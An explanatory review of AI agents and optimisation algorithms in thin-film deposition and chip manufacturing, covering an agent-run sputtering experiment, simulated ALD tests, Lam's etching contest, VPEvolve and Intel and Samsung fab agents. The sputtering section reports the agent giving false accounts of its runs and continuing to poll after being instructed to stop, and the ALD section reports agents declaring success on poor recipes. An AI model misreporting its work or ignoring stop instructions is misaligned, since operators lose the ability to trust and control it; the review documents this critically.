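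The six past carbon runs had agreed to within 5%, which showed that the rate had been steady but not that it still held. The two new mirrors differed by only 0.8%, so the error was systematic and a new recipe could correct it.

The agent assumed that each layer starts growing only after a short delay, or dead time:

thickness = r·(t − t₀),

with t₀ = 6.07 s for both materials and new rates r of 0.05516 nm/s for carbon and 0.04718 for ruthenium. For carbon, 103.55 seconds minus the dead time leaves 97.48 seconds, and 97.48 × 0.05516 gives the 5.38 nm it wanted. For ruthenium, the same formula gives 37.29 seconds.

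| Run | Carbon time | Ruthenium time | Average period | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 133.43 s | 31.26 s | 8.254 nm | 20.5% |
| 3, same recipe | 133.43 s | 31.26 s | 8.191 nm | 19.6% |
| 4, first correction | 103.55 s | 37.29 s | 6.695 nm | 2.26% |
| 5, second correction | 103.0 s | 43.3 s | 6.796 nm | 0.79% |

Both corrected mirrors passed, but only the second had an average period within 0.1 nm of the target. The first was off by 0.155 nm. The second mirror's period still shrank by 0.11 nm from the first pair to the last, and nobody found out why.

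The agent's formula predicted carbon to within 0.7% in both corrected runs, but it was probably wrong about ruthenium. If a fixed dead time explained the thin layers, longer exposures should have deposited more ruthenium per second, because the delay would take up a smaller share of each exposure. By a rough calculation from the published thicknesses, the rate instead fell from 0.038 nm per second in the first recipe to 0.034 and then 0.033. In run 6 the agent deposited a single thick ruthenium film, which grew at 0.0303 nm per second, 36% below the recorded rate. Penkov and colleagues conclude that the source had weakened by about a third.

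The error shrank anyway, because the agent saw too little ruthenium after run 4 and lengthened the exposure again. Scaling the carbon and ruthenium times in proportion to the first measurements would have given about 102 and 39 seconds, close to the agent's own choice, so the correction didn't need a sophisticated model. It is more impressive that the agent did this as part of a longer job, in which it also wrote valid recipes, ran them and dealt with interruptions.

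Feedback was slow because the X-ray measurements took place outside the laboratory and the results came back the next day. Other groups have tried to shorten this wait. The University of Chicago's *Fully automated lab system learns to grow materials on its own* describes a system that deposits vaporised material, measures the result and plans the next attempt with a machine-learning model, not a language model. According to Penkov and colleagues, the system first grows a throwaway calibration layer on every sample. Such a layer could have revealed the fast carbon deposition before the machine spent an hour and a half on the mirror.

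Measuring the film while it grows would be faster still. A common method is to bounce an electron beam off the surface at a shallow angle and watch how the pattern it makes changes. *An Open-Source Hardware and Software Toolkit to Enable Agentic RHEED-Guided Thin-Film Synthesis* (Haque, Rouleau and colleagues, 2026) describes software and electronics, built at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, that automate this measurement and let AI agents use it. In a demonstration, an agent chose and ran the analyses from a request in plain English. The researchers left control of the growth itself to future work.

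### Why the emulator gave no warning

Before using the chamber, the team had the agent practise on an emulator of the machine. The agent calculated the same layer times, asked the operator about two recipe settings, then uploaded a valid recipe and started it. The team stopped the emulator after 24 of the 30 pairs to free time for the real runs.

The emulator did not simulate film growth, and adding a growth model would not have caught the error by itself. Such a model needs deposition rates, and the recorded rates would have given a period of 6.85 nm. The team had to deposit some carbon and measure it to discover that it was arriving faster than the recorded rate.

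The emulator also caused a mistake. At the end of a recipe, one pressure setting fully opened the emulated throttle valve but left the real valve nearly closed. The team had put this setting in the agent's instructions, so somebody had to release the valve by hand after the first full run.

Another error could have had worse consequences. The machine's configuration file had the labels of the argon and nitrogen valves swapped, and the emulator used the same file, so a recipe could work in the emulator but open the wrong gas valve on the machine. No safety check could detect the swap, but Penkov noticed it before the chamber runs.

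### A command accepted is not a command carried out

When the agent sent a command that changed something, the control software replied as soon as it had accepted the request. An interlock could still block the action afterwards, and the refusal would appear only in the event log. Several other replies and readings were misleading in similar ways:

| What the caller received | What was happening |
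|---|---|
| Normal readings from the power supplies | The readings were old, and the supplies were delivering 0 volts |
| Acceptance of a power-supply command in the wrong format | The software discarded the command without logging it, and the supply stayed off |
| Completion of a step that waits for a certain pressure | A brief surge of gas had passed the target, and the pressure had not settled there |
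| A reply to an abort command | The shutdown had only begun and took about 30 seconds |
| An active alarm | An alarm had occurred since the last reset, and might be over |

The discarded command involved the direct-control tool, which the agent could not use in the chamber runs, but the stale readings did affect the agent. In run 1, its first attempt paused because a power supply rejected a setting name that the recipe checker had let through, and the agent aborted. No plasma formed on the second attempt, and nobody established why. The agent could not tell from its readings, but a team member saw that there was no discharge and ordered the abort.

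Penkov and colleagues recommend checking the machine's state with a second call after every command. This catches a command that the software ignored or an interlock blocked, but only if the second reading is current, which it wasn't in run 1. An independent sensor that detects the plasma's light would be a stronger check.

After a lost connection, the MCP server resends only requests for information. This avoids sending a command twice, a problem that Du and colleagues warn about at beamlines.

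At the start of run 2, the operator forgot to load the glass, and the machine completed the entire recipe on an empty holder. The machine has no sensor to detect the glass, so every step succeeded as far as the agent could tell. The team discovered the mistake during a thickness check the same day.

The agent handled one fault well. From the second attempt of run 2 onward, the first pressure command of each recipe failed to take effect and the recipe paused. This happened five times in a row. Each time, the agent read the log and retried, and the recipe continued without human help. Recovering mattered because a paused recipe left the valves open and the gas flowing.

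Penkov and colleagues list 16 "failure modes of the agent-facing interface", 13 of which were still unresolved when the experiments ended. The list is broader than that description suggests, as it includes the missing glass, faults in the electronic notebook and an agent process that stopped because its login had expired. Seven entries concern the control software, its settings, the emulator or a standard recipe, and two concern the server that linked the agent to the machine.

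### The agent's own mistakes

None of the 16 entries blames the agent, because the list covers faults and not decisions. Penkov and colleagues discuss five poor decisions separately.

The agent's most serious mistake was to keep the original time for the thick adhesion layer. It had assumed that a rate measured on very thin ruthenium layers would hold for a seven-minute exposure. X-ray fits put the layer at about 13 nm rather than 19.7 nm, but the agent judged these figures unreliable, somewhat understandably because the first fits of that layer were poor, and changed nothing. By the time it accepted the evidence, the team was about to end the experiments.

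The agent also looked only at the average period and never mentioned that the period varied through the stack. When the control software refused three uploads because it was in local mode, the agent kept checking for remote mode, although its instructions were to stop. Some of its reports were wrong. For example, it claimed that run 1 had deposited part of the adhesion layer, although no plasma had formed. These false claims resemble the invented setpoint changes in Joo and Kim's tests, but they did not affect any recipe.

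The fifth criticism is that the agent used the last deposition for a single ruthenium film when the study needed another mirror. This seems a little harsh, because the film let the team measure directly how far the ruthenium source had weakened, which another mirror would have shown less clearly.

The agent made one of its better decisions after run 3, when it had a quick thickness measurement but no X-ray result yet. It waited for the X-ray result instead of depositing another film based on the quick measurement alone. The instrument used for the quick measurement later turned out to read 8 to 9% low.

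### What people did

The agent chose the layer times, the order of the layers, the valve positions and the way to start the discharge. People did the rest, with some help from the supervising session:

- They chose the mirror's design, the gas pressure and flows, and the thickness of the adhesion layer.
- They amended the agent's instructions seven times, for example to explain the gas system and to require a check that both discharges were burning.
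- They cleaned and loaded the glass, switched the machine to remote mode and answered the agent's questions.
- They measured every mirror, fitted the X-ray curves, and approved the first corrected recipe before it ran.
- The supervising session passed on the measurements, restarted one run after the login failure and stopped two agent sessions, one of which was working from an outdated measurement.

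The agent's model fees came to about $42, which doesn't include any of this work.

### How much four mirrors can show

The experiment's measure of success is unusually good for this field because the team set the threshold in advance, the agent couldn't alter the measurements, and X-ray reflection depends directly on the period. The experiment's weaknesses come from the limited amount of testing.

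Only four mirrors received a score, and two of them came from the same recipe, so the agent corrected a recipe just twice, on one machine and with one pair of materials. Mirrors made with identical timings can differ by 1.7%, so some of the improvement from 2.26% to 0.79% could be chance, but the improvement from 20% to about 2% is far too large to be explained that way.

The team had also planned to deposit a mirror from a recipe that a person had written for the current software, but never did. That run could have narrowed down why the old layer times stopped working, which remains unknown. The carbon source may have changed, or the switch to new control software may have affected the exposures. The agent's design may also have contributed, since it kept both sources powered throughout and used the shutter to choose between them.

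The change of model matters less, because all the scores come from Claude Fable 5.1, which took over at run 2. Claude Opus 5 did the emulator run and the failed first run, so the scores can't be used to compare the two models.

Penkov owns the company that sells the control software, the emulator and the notebook, and other team members have ties to that company or to the machine's builder. Their openness about the software's faults counts in their favour. But they attribute every defect they list to something other than the agent, which suits a company that sells tools for agents, so another laboratory should repeat the work.

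### Simulated atomic layer deposition

Other researchers have tested agents on simulations of a related method, atomic layer deposition (ALD), which is widely used in chip production. Each cycle exposes the surface to one gas, flushes the chamber, exposes the surface to a second gas and flushes again. Each gas reacts only with sites that the other has prepared, so growth stops once every site has reacted. An engineer looks for the shortest doses that let every site react, because shorter doses leave the layer incomplete and longer ones waste time and gas.

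Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, gave this task to agents built on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In the simulator, the growth per cycle was

g = g₀ · (1 − e^(−k₁t₁)) · (1 − e^(−k₂t₂)) / (1 − e^(−k₁t₁ − k₂t₂)),

where g₀ is the full growth, t₁ and t₂ are the two dose times, and k₁ and k₂ measure how fast each gas reacts. For a fast process with k₁ = 5 and k₂ = 4 per second, doses of 0.2 seconds give only 42% of the full growth. Doses of 0.9 and 1.1 seconds, close to what the agents typically chose, give about 98%.

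The agents themselves decided when they had finished, and declared success in 199 of 200 runs. Half of their recipes were within about 2% of full growth. But for a slow process that started from very short doses, GPT-5's recipes averaged only 86% of full growth and o3's 92%. In one set of ten runs, three of the final recipes used dose times that the agent had never tried.

The agents did worse when the process had a hidden flaw. Yanguas-Gil added a side reaction that kept the film growing for as long as the first gas flowed, so growth never levelled off, however long the dose. The o3 agent recognised this in three of ten runs, and in five or six of ten when the effect was stronger. Its reasoning was mostly sound, but the runs that missed the flaw had generally tried only shorter doses, where growth still looked as if it might level off.

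An agent's own report of success is therefore weak evidence. In the sputtering experiment, the recipe for the 8.25 nm mirror passed the recipe checker and ran to its last step without an alarm, so an agent that scored itself on those facts would have wrongly reported success.

The agents were deliberately basic, with short prompts, and newer models have since replaced o3 and GPT-5, so the failure rates may be out of date. Yanguas-Gil found that the agents needed about as many experiments as a human expert, typically 10 to 15, but had no significant advantage over conventional algorithms at pure optimisation. Their main attraction is that they can respond to different requests in plain language.

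An agent may also need to know what a good result looks like. In *LLM Agents for Knowledge Discovery in Atomic Layer Processing*, Werbrouck, Lindsay and colleagues (2025) let an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro explore a simulated reactor with invented chemicals. In one set-up, the reaction needed a heated ingredient and a dose of at least 40 seconds. The agent never found this, even with twice as much reactor time, and described a process with very little growth. Werbrouck and colleagues then told it roughly how much a single layer should weigh. In one of three runs, it found and completed the slow reaction. In another it still did not find the reaction, and in the third it mistook the breakdown of a heated chemical for normal growth.

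The simulated reactor accepts the same recipe files as the group's real reactors, so connecting the agent to real equipment would be easy. As with the sputtering emulator, a shared file format is not evidence that the recipes would make good films.

Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory have connected agents to a real atomic layer deposition (ALD) machine. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) reviews tests of how well different models write commands for it. The average score was 0.96 out of 1 when the request named the chemicals, but 0.82 when it named only the desired film and the model had to choose the chemicals. On the second kind of request, o3 still scored 0.96 and GPT-5 scored 0.93. Models did worse on processes that are rare in the scientific literature. The tests scored each command by comparing it with the correct one,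 so a model could get full marks without the machine depositing a film.

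## Developing a chip-making process: a simulated contest between engineers and algorithms

The sputtering agent in the previous section had two layer times to correct, but an engineer developing a new step for a chip plant may have to find 11 settings that work together, at more than $1,000 a trial. The equipment maker Lam Research compared engineers with algorithms on a simulated version of this job. Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) report in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* that algorithms working alone rarely beat the best engineer. When an algorithm took over partway through that engineer's work, the cost fell by half.

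### Why a recipe is expensive to find

Plasma etching cuts holes and trenches into the layers on a silicon wafer, the disc that carries the chips. A mask covers the wafer except where the holes and trenches should go. As in sputtering, the machine makes a plasma, but here the plasma's ions and reactive fragments turn the exposed material into gases.

To etch silicon dioxide, engineers use gases that contain carbon and fluorine. The gases also deposit a Teflon-like coating that protects the mask and the walls of the hole. Too much coating can stop the etch, while too little lets the plasma eat away the mask and widen the hole. Oxygen thins the coating, so the right oxygen flow depends on the other gas flows. Because the settings interact in many such ways, an engineer can't find the best value of each in turn.

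Every trial uses a wafer, machine time and an electron microscope. Engineers typically try about a hundred combinations out of many trillions. *Big data, little data, and virtual twins* (Gottscho, 2024), a talk by a Lam executive who worked on the contest, puts a real trial at $1,000 and half a day, and a simulated one at 11 cents and eight minutes. Lam had trained a neural network to imitate its simulator, using 240,533 simulations that cost about $30,000. The same number of real trials would cost about $240 million, which rules out the usual remedy of collecting more data.

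### The rules of the game

The players had to etch a hole about 200 nm wide and 2,500 nm deep. They chose the gas pressure, two power levels, five gas flows, two settings for pulsing the power and the wafer temperature. The simulator returned six measurements and a picture of the hole in cross-section. Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond*, reprint the targets:

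| Measurement | Target |
|---|---|
| Depth | 2,250 to 2,750 nm |
| Etching speed | More than 100 nm a minute |
| Mask left at the end (750 nm at the start) | More than 350 nm |
| Width at the top | 190 to 210 nm |
| Width at the top minus width near the bottom | −15 to 15 nm |
| Width at the widest point | 190 to 210 nm |

A recipe had to meet all six targets at once. Kanarik and colleagues tried 35,000 random recipes and put the odds of success at 0.003%, meaning about one of them worked. Even so, a 20 nm window is far wider than the atomic-scale accuracy they want from models of real processes.

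Players could submit several recipes together as a batch. The game charged

cost = $1,000 × (number of recipes + number of batches),

and the total when a player first met the target was the "cost to target". It covered wafers, measurements and machine time, but not salaries.

Six process engineers with doctorates played, three senior engineers with more than seven years of experience and three junior ones with less than one. Three people with no relevant experience also took part for reference. The engineers usually submitted four recipes at a time and changed only one or two settings in 95% of their choices. They made quick progress at first, then struggled to meet all six targets together. Senior engineers spent about half as much as junior ones for the same progress. The winner, a senior engineer, spent $105,000 on 84 recipes in 21 batches.

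### How Bayesian optimisation chooses a trial

The computer players were three versions of Bayesian optimisation, the method that researchers had also used on cell-free protein mixtures. The most successful version worked like this:

1. It tried 32 recipes spread randomly across the full range of settings and scored each by its distance from the target.
2. It fitted a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, to the scores. This model assumes that similar recipes get similar scores. For any untried recipe x, it gives a predicted score μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), which is larger far from the recipes already tried.
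3. It chose the recipe with the lowest value of μ(x) − κ·σ(x), where κ sets how strongly the algorithm favours unexplored areas.
4. It ran that recipe, added the result to its data and returned to step 2.

Suppose κ = 1 and, using invented numbers, recipe A has a predicted distance of 0.30 with an uncertainty of 0.05, while recipe B has a predicted distance of 0.40 with an uncertainty of 0.20. Subtracting the uncertainty gives A 0.25 and B 0.20, so the algorithm tries B, even though A's predicted distance is smaller. If B turns out to be 0.45 from the target, the uncertainty around it shrinks and A becomes the better choice. An engineer can see the trial of B as a waste of $2,000.

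### Why the algorithms lost on their own

Each algorithm was run 100 times, and only 13 of the 300 runs beat the winning engineer. Kanarik and colleagues stopped most runs at a cost of $105,000 to save computing time. They let one continue, and it met the target at $739,000.

Their explanation is that the algorithms had no information about etching and wasted trials on regions with no good recipes. Testing every combination of just one high and one low value for each of the 11 settings would take 2,048 recipes, so 32 random ones provide very little information. The engineers could rule out most of the possible recipes before their first trial.

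The rules also made the contest harder for the algorithms. They submitted one recipe per batch, at $2,000 each, whereas an engineer who submitted four together paid $1,250 each. The 32 starting recipes cost at least $33,000, so an algorithm could test at most 36 more before its spending reached the engineer's total. The algorithms also did not use the pictures of the hole. And they had to beat the best of six engineers, whose winning run may have involved some luck. A version that submitted several recipes per batch might have done better, though probably not well enough to close the large gap.

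### Finding the moment to hand over

Kanarik and colleagues then gave the algorithms the winner's early results, along with narrower limits on the settings. They marked five points on the winner's run, from A (earliest) to E (latest), and started each algorithm 100 times from each point. The table shows how often the total cost, including the engineer's trials, was below $105,000.

| Statistical model in the algorithm | Alone | Taking over at point A |
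|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Under 1% | 20% |
| Model that compares good and bad trials | 2% | 43% |
| Gaussian process | 11% | 42% |

Much of the help came from the narrower limits. Random choices within those limits would beat the engineer about 13% of the time, slightly more often than the best algorithm did when working alone on the full range.

All three algorithms did best when they took over at point C, where the version with the Gaussian process reached the target at a median cost of $52,000. The cost plotted against the handover point forms a V, because the algorithms had too little data if they took over earlier, and if they took over later, the engineer had already paid for slow fine-tuning trials that were of little use to them.

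This method can't find the best handover point for a new process, because it requires a finished run and hundreds of repeats. In an interview with Silicon Semiconductor, *A hybrid approach optimises semiconductor process development* (2023), Kanarik acknowledged that the team had identified the point only in retrospect, and that it depends on the engineer, the algorithm and the process. She added that handing over somewhat early or late still saved money. An engineer might reasonably hand over when the quick early progress ends, but the team did not test this rule.

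The contest predates current language-model agents. Its algorithms lacked a general knowledge of plasma chemistry, which such agents might provide, so an agent could perhaps do some of the expert's early work. Lam's simulator is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily test this. Yanguas-Gil's tests on simulated atomic layer deposition don't settle the question, because those agents had to choose only two dose times.

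Gu and colleagues, one of whom works at Lam, claim a far larger improvement without a language model. Their method trains one neural network to imitate the machine and another to propose a recipe for a given result. It met the same targets after five rounds of trials, compared with at least 20 for Lam's combined approach and 84 for a senior engineer. But the machine it imitated was itself a simulation, and they copied the other two figures from Lam's contest instead of rerunning it under the same conditions. The five rounds also exclude the data needed to train the first network, which would be expensive to collect from real wafers.

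### VPEvolve: a language model that edits mask recipes

Before a plant etches a pattern, it prints that pattern on the wafer by shining light through a mask. The features are so small that the light blurs them, rounding corners and shifting edges. Software compensates by distorting the shapes on the mask. The software's recipe has a few dozen lines of general settings and can have thousands of lines of rules for particular shapes. Engineers add rules as they find errors, and a new rule can interfere with an old one.

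*VPEvolve* (Li, Dong and colleagues, September 2026) gave this editing job to a language-model agent. In each trial, the agent studies the recipe and the remaining errors, then changes a general setting, adds a local rule or runs a diagnostic test. A checking program rejects forbidden commands and excessive shifts. Calibre, a commercial tool from Siemens, then corrects the mask and simulates the print. The system keeps the new recipe only if the largest error falls and the result stays within limits on average error, sensitivity to focus and exposure, and difficulty of making the mask. The same model records lessons for later trials.

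The test used 20 small pieces of chip layout, ten from a polysilicon layer and ten from a metal layer, with ten trials each. Li and colleagues compared VPEvolve with Bayesian optimisation and six other language-model agents. The table gives the largest distance between a printed edge and its intended position, averaged over the ten pieces.

| Method | Polysilicon | Metal |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 18.3 nm | 22.1 nm |
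| Bayesian optimisation | 17.9 nm | 21.8 nm |
| ReAct, the best of the other agents | 16.5 nm | 17.8 nm |
| VPEvolve without memory of earlier trials | 8.1 nm | 16.1 nm |
| VPEvolve | 5.4 nm | 15.7 nm |

The comparison with Bayesian optimisation is uneven because that method could only tune general settings, while the agents could also write local rules. VPEvolve's lead over the other agents is more informative, because they had the same editing actions. But each method ran only once on each piece of layout, so it is hard to judge how much the results vary by chance.

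Most of the benefit seems to come from the manuals, layout tools and engineering guidance that people gave the agent, rather than from its ability to learn from its own trials, which Li and colleagues emphasise. The version without memory achieved about 80% of the improvement on polysilicon and over 90% on metal. On polysilicon, the median error fell to 8.4 nm after a single trial, before the agent had any lessons to reuse.

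This is the reverse of Lam's contest, in which the algorithms were weakest at the start. But the agent had an easier task at first because it was given a working recipe. Its main model was Qwen3.6-27B, small enough to run on four graphics processors. Six other models also improved on the starting recipes, but none matched Qwen's results. Their settings differed, and some ran with reasoning switched off, so the results are not a fair ranking of the models.

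Li and colleagues do not report testing the results on a real wafer. Calibre guided the agent and also produced the final scores, so if its model of the printing process is wrong, the agent could have learned to exploit the error and the scores would not reveal it.

### From the game to real wafers

Kanarik originally wanted to hold Lam's contest on real wafers. Gottscho suggested a simulation, which avoided random differences between wafers and let the team repeat the same game many times. The team adjusted the simulator until it reproduced the trends in real etching data, though not the exact results. Gottscho's conference abstract, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, describes the virtual environment as "not precisely predictive".

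A recipe that wins the game might therefore etch a poor hole in a real chamber. Lam's claim, however, is about the strategy, which is more likely to carry over because expert knowledge should help most when data is scarce. The 50% saving is less certain. Kanarik and colleagues list noise and drift among the factors that could move the best handover point, and the outdated deposition rates in the sputtering experiment show how much a real machine's behaviour can change.

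Lam says the strategy works on real processes. Kanarik told Silicon Semiconductor that the company was already using it "with good results", and told Semiconductor Engineering that this work "further validates" the approach. Neither article gives the number of trials or the cost, and Lam doesn't appear to have published a comparison on real wafers since.

The closest independent evidence comes from laser dicing, which cuts a finished wafer into separate chips. *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Leeftink, Doll and colleagues, 2025) tested Bayesian optimisation on an industrial machine with production wafers. The algorithm chose 11 settings for three passes of the laser, and a technician ran the trials and took the measurements. The process took 174 trials, four wafers and about three weeks. An engineer normally needs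 two to four weeks and two or three wafers, so the method saved expert labour but not time or material.

| Recipe | Wafers per hour | Cuts with chipped edges |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 3.70 | 50% (not acceptable) |
| Standard recipe, refined by an engineer | 3.01 | 1% |
| Best recipe the algorithm tried | 2.81 | 2% |
| Best recipe according to its final model | 3.25 | 10% |
| The same recipe, refined by an engineer | 4.03 | 5% |

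Leeftink and colleagues highlight a 34% gain in speed, but this came from the last recipe, which an engineer had improved. Without the engineer's help, the gain was 8%. The chips were about as strong as those from the engineer's original recipe, although the evidence for this is weak. The final comparison also used only one wafer per recipe.

Here the computer went first and the engineer last, the opposite of Lam's order. This may have worked because trials were cheap. More than 40 fitted on each wafer, whereas Lam's game charged for a wafer with every recipe. The algorithm also started with more help than Lam's, because experts had decided how to weigh speed against quality and an earlier run on plain silicon had provided some information about the process. Leeftink and colleagues did not test the human-first order, so their result doesn't show which order is better for dicing.

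With fewer settings, people can do much of the search themselves. *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* (2026) used Bayesian optimisation to tune four settings on a real sputtering machine. A person then searched the same ranges by hand, mostly one setting at a time, and nearly matched the algorithm's best film after 58 runs. However, the person followed a strategy that the researchers had drawn from the algorithm's results, so the manual search was not fully independent.

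## Running a chip plant, and what a factory game leaves out

Once engineers have a working recipe, a chip plant runs it on wafer after wafer, and conventional software already controls most of that routine. The AI agents that chipmakers have described using in working plants mainly help engineers diagnose problems. Intel's agents can create maintenance orders but cannot change equipment settings. Samsung hasn't made clear what its agents can change.

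### What already runs by software

Wafers travel through the plant in sealed boxes that usually hold 25. In a modern plant, vehicles on ceiling rails carry the boxes between machines. A program called the manufacturing execution system (MES) tracks each batch and the step it needs next. When a machine becomes free, dispatching software picks its next batch.

Dispatching is harder than supplying a production line in Factorio, because a wafer goes through hundreds of steps and returns to the same kinds of machine many times. New wafers and nearly finished ones compete for the same machine. The software has to weigh deadlines, the time it takes to switch recipes, and limits on how long a wafer can safely wait between steps.

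When the batch arrives, the factory's host computer selects or downloads the recipe and starts the machine. Many plants also correct recipes automatically between batches, which engineers call run-to-run control. Suppose a polishing machine has to remove 500 nm and the software expects a rate of 250 nm a minute, so it sets two minutes. Only 480 nm comes off, a rate of 240. The software moves its estimate part of the way towards the new value,

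new estimate = 0.3·240 + 0.7·250 = 247 nm a minute,

and sets 121.5 seconds for the next batch. Moving only part of the way keeps one odd measurement from causing a large change. A rule like this would have started correcting the outdated carbon rate in the sputtering experiment after the first mirror, without a language model.

Fault-detection software compares each machine's temperature, pressure, gas flows and power with their normal patterns. If the readings stray too far, it can stop the machine or hold the batch.

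### SECS/GEM messages

These programs reach the machines through SECS/GEM, the chip industry's messaging standard. Each type of message has a stream number for its subject and a function number for its purpose. Odd functions open an exchange, and the next even number is the reply. Processing one batch might involve these:

| Message | Sender | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| S1F3 | Host | Asks for current values, such as the chamber pressure |
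| S7F3 | Host | Sends a recipe |
| S2F41 | Host | Gives a command, such as starting a named recipe |
| S6F11 | Machine | Reports an event, such as the end of a step, with selected readings |
| S5F1 | Machine | Reports that an alarm has started or cleared |

The machine replies to a start command with a code. A 0 means it has carried out the command, a 2 means it can't do so now, and a 4 means it has accepted the command and will report completion later. Software that treated a 4 as success would make the mistake the sputtering team warned about, because the machine may still fail to finish.

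A developer could turn each message into a tool for an agent, and the choice of tools would determine what the agent could do. An agent given only S1F3 and the machine's own reports could diagnose faults but change nothing, while one given S7F3 and S2F41 could load a new recipe and run it.

*SemiFA* (Kaushik, 2026) describes a system of the first kind. It combines an image of a defective wafer, alarms and readings received over SECS/GEM, and the five most similar past cases. A small language model that also takes images then suggests causes and recipe changes, such as polishing for 5% less time. The system writes a report in 48 seconds, while an expert's review can take several hours, but its speed doesn't show that the diagnosis is right. In Kaushik's test of the reasoning, another language model, GPT-4o, scored the full system 0.86 points higher on a five-point scale than a version that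 received only the image.

### What engineers still do

Diagnosis is slow because a defect found today may come from a step the wafer went through weeks ago, on any of several machines. According to Kaushik, a complete failure analysis takes days to weeks.

After a fault, engineers also have to decide what to do with the wafers inside the machine, fix the cause and restart. Maintenance means opening the chamber, cleaning its walls and replacing parts that the plasma has worn away. Before the machine returns to production, engineers qualify it by running test wafers and checking that the results are within limits.

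Qualifying a new machine or material takes far more work, and chipmakers are reluctant to use one with no production record. SK hynix, a Korean memory maker, is therefore building a plant with about 50 machines where suppliers can test products under production conditions. One or two machines wouldn't be enough because hundreds of production steps affect each other. Segye Ilbo's *상생협력으로 K반도체 경쟁력 강화나선 SK하이닉스…용인 트리니티 팹 현장 가보니* gives the total cost as 874.6 billion won, roughly $600 million, and the planned opening as May 2027.

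### Intel's agents watch the water, not the wafers

Intel's agents cover the equipment that supplies the plant with ultrapure water, cooling, gases and chemicals, but not the machines that process wafers, according to 이 (2026), *인텔 팹에 들어간 '에이전틱 AI'…이상 감지 30% 단축·750만 달러 절감*, in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times. Faults in these supplies can still be expensive. Intel requires water with less than 0.7 parts per billion of organic carbon, and exceeding that limit can halt lithography, the step that prints patterns on the wafers.

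Seeq, a company that sells industrial analytics software, provides the program that coordinates the agents. Seeq's *From Insight to Action* describes what happens when something looks wrong in a water system:

1. An anomaly-detection agent records the event, the sensors involved and the type of equipment.
2. A coordinating agent, Agent Q, collects the relevant readings, the equipment's details and its maintenance history.
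3. A third agent searches Intel's manuals and procedures and returns recommended actions with a reference to the original document, so that an engineer can check them.
4. If the equipment needs maintenance, a fourth agent can create a work order.

An engineer reviews the result, and technicians do the work. Accounts differ on whether a person approves every work order. 이 reports that engineers give final approval, but *From Automation to Autonomy* (Bradley, Athawale and Sampathkumaran, 2026) describes a score from 0 to 100 for how abnormal the readings are. A score above 95 can trigger a work order automatically.

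Intel's design gives agents more control than its deployed agents have. The design, by Bradley and colleagues at Intel, includes a connection through which agents could adjust setpoints and valves, with human approval for high-risk actions. Five months later, Ogunseye (2026), in *Modernizing Facility Operations with Condition-Based Maintenance and Agent Q*, reported that Intel's agents could not change or delete existing work orders, or "interface directly with equipment controls or safety systems". On the ladder of authority, they read and advise, and they write only to the maintenance system.

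### Which savings came from agents

이 reported on 25 October 2026 that Intel had used several agents over the previous eight months, found anomalies 30% faster and saved about $7.5 million a year in one case. But Bradley and colleagues had published both figures in January, before those eight months began. In its announcement of a September webinar, the industry association SEMI (2026) wrote that Intel "is projecting" the 30%, although Bradley and colleagues had presented it as a result of early deployments.

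Bradley and colleagues call the $7.5 million an estimate and credit it to a model that predicts when the resin that purifies the water will wear out. The model forecasts 90 days ahead, compared with 30 for the earlier method. Intel began piloting such models in 2024 and 2025 and only started adding the coordinated agents in 2026. The forecast may well be worth the money, but the estimate is little evidence of what the agents contribute.

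An estimate like this also depends on failures that never happened. Preventing one $7.5 million stoppage a year would produce the figure, and so would preventing ten that cost $750,000 each. Intel has not published how many stoppages it expected or what they would have cost.

Some of the savings come from simple changes. Ogunseye reports that Intel saves about $600,000 a year by servicing compressors after a certain number of running hours, instead of once or twice a year as if they ran all the time. This schedule requires a record of running hours and a rule, but no language model.

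The number of alerts is a better argument for agents. Seeq says that process engineers get thousands of anomaly emails a day, and even a good detector can produce many false alerts. Bradley and colleagues report models that catch more than 97% of anomalies with a false-positive rate below 5%. As a made-up example, suppose software checks 10,000 pieces of equipment, 10 of which are failing, and wrongly flags 4% of the healthy ones. Engineers would receive about 10 correct alerts and 400 false ones. Intel doesn't define its false-positive rate, and if it means that under 5% of the alerts are false, the problem is much smaller. An agent that collects the evidence for each alert could save a lot of time without access to the controls, as long as it doesn't dismiss the 10 real ones.

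### Samsung's claim about recovery time

Samsung's agents work closer to the wafers. Yong Ho Song, head of the AI centre in Samsung's chip division, described them at Nvidia's GTC conference on 17 March 2026. When plant data look abnormal, an alert goes to a coordinating program, which examines the machine through a diagnostic agent and a link to the older control systems. Then "the AI immediately initiates action", according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids... "Robots Inspect Equipment"* (2026).

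That action could be a new setting, a stopped machine or just a diagnostic program. In its account of the talk, Samsung (2026) mentions "corrective actions" in process control but doesn't explain who or what carries them out. For yield, the share of chips that work, it says only that AI analyses deviations and recommends further diagnosis. 김 (2026) gives the most specific description in *삼성, 엔비디아와 구축할 미래 반도체 팹 최초 공개…“세계 최고 고품질 칩 생산”*, reporting that the agents detect anomalies and automatically run predictive-maintenance tools, and that engineers restore the equipment. This fits diagnosis better than control, but it doesn't rule out that some agents change settings.

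Song also said that recovery time had fallen to about a third of what it was. 김 links this to the agents, while Asia Business Daily links it to robots that deliver parts and inspect machines as software displays their work on a digital twin. Those robots appeared in a video of a future plant, so if the figure comes from the video, it is a goal rather than a measurement. Samsung's written account does not include the figure.

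A real improvement of that size would be valuable. The share of time in which a machine can work is

availability = time between failures / (time between failures + recovery time).

A machine that fails after every 100 hours of work and takes 6 hours to recover is available 94.3% of the time. Cutting the recovery time to 2 hours raises availability to 98.0%, so the plant gets more wafers from the same equipment.

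None of the main claims from either company comes with a published method:

| Claim | What would make it possible to check |
|---|---|
| Intel: anomalies in ultrapure water found 30% faster | Detection times before and after, and the number of anomalies |
| Intel: $7.5 million saved a year | The expected number of stoppages and the cost of each |
| Intel: technicians' workload 15 to 20% lower | How Intel measured workload, and over what period |
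| Intel: about 120,000 hours of labour saved a year | Which tasks Intel counted, and how long they took before |
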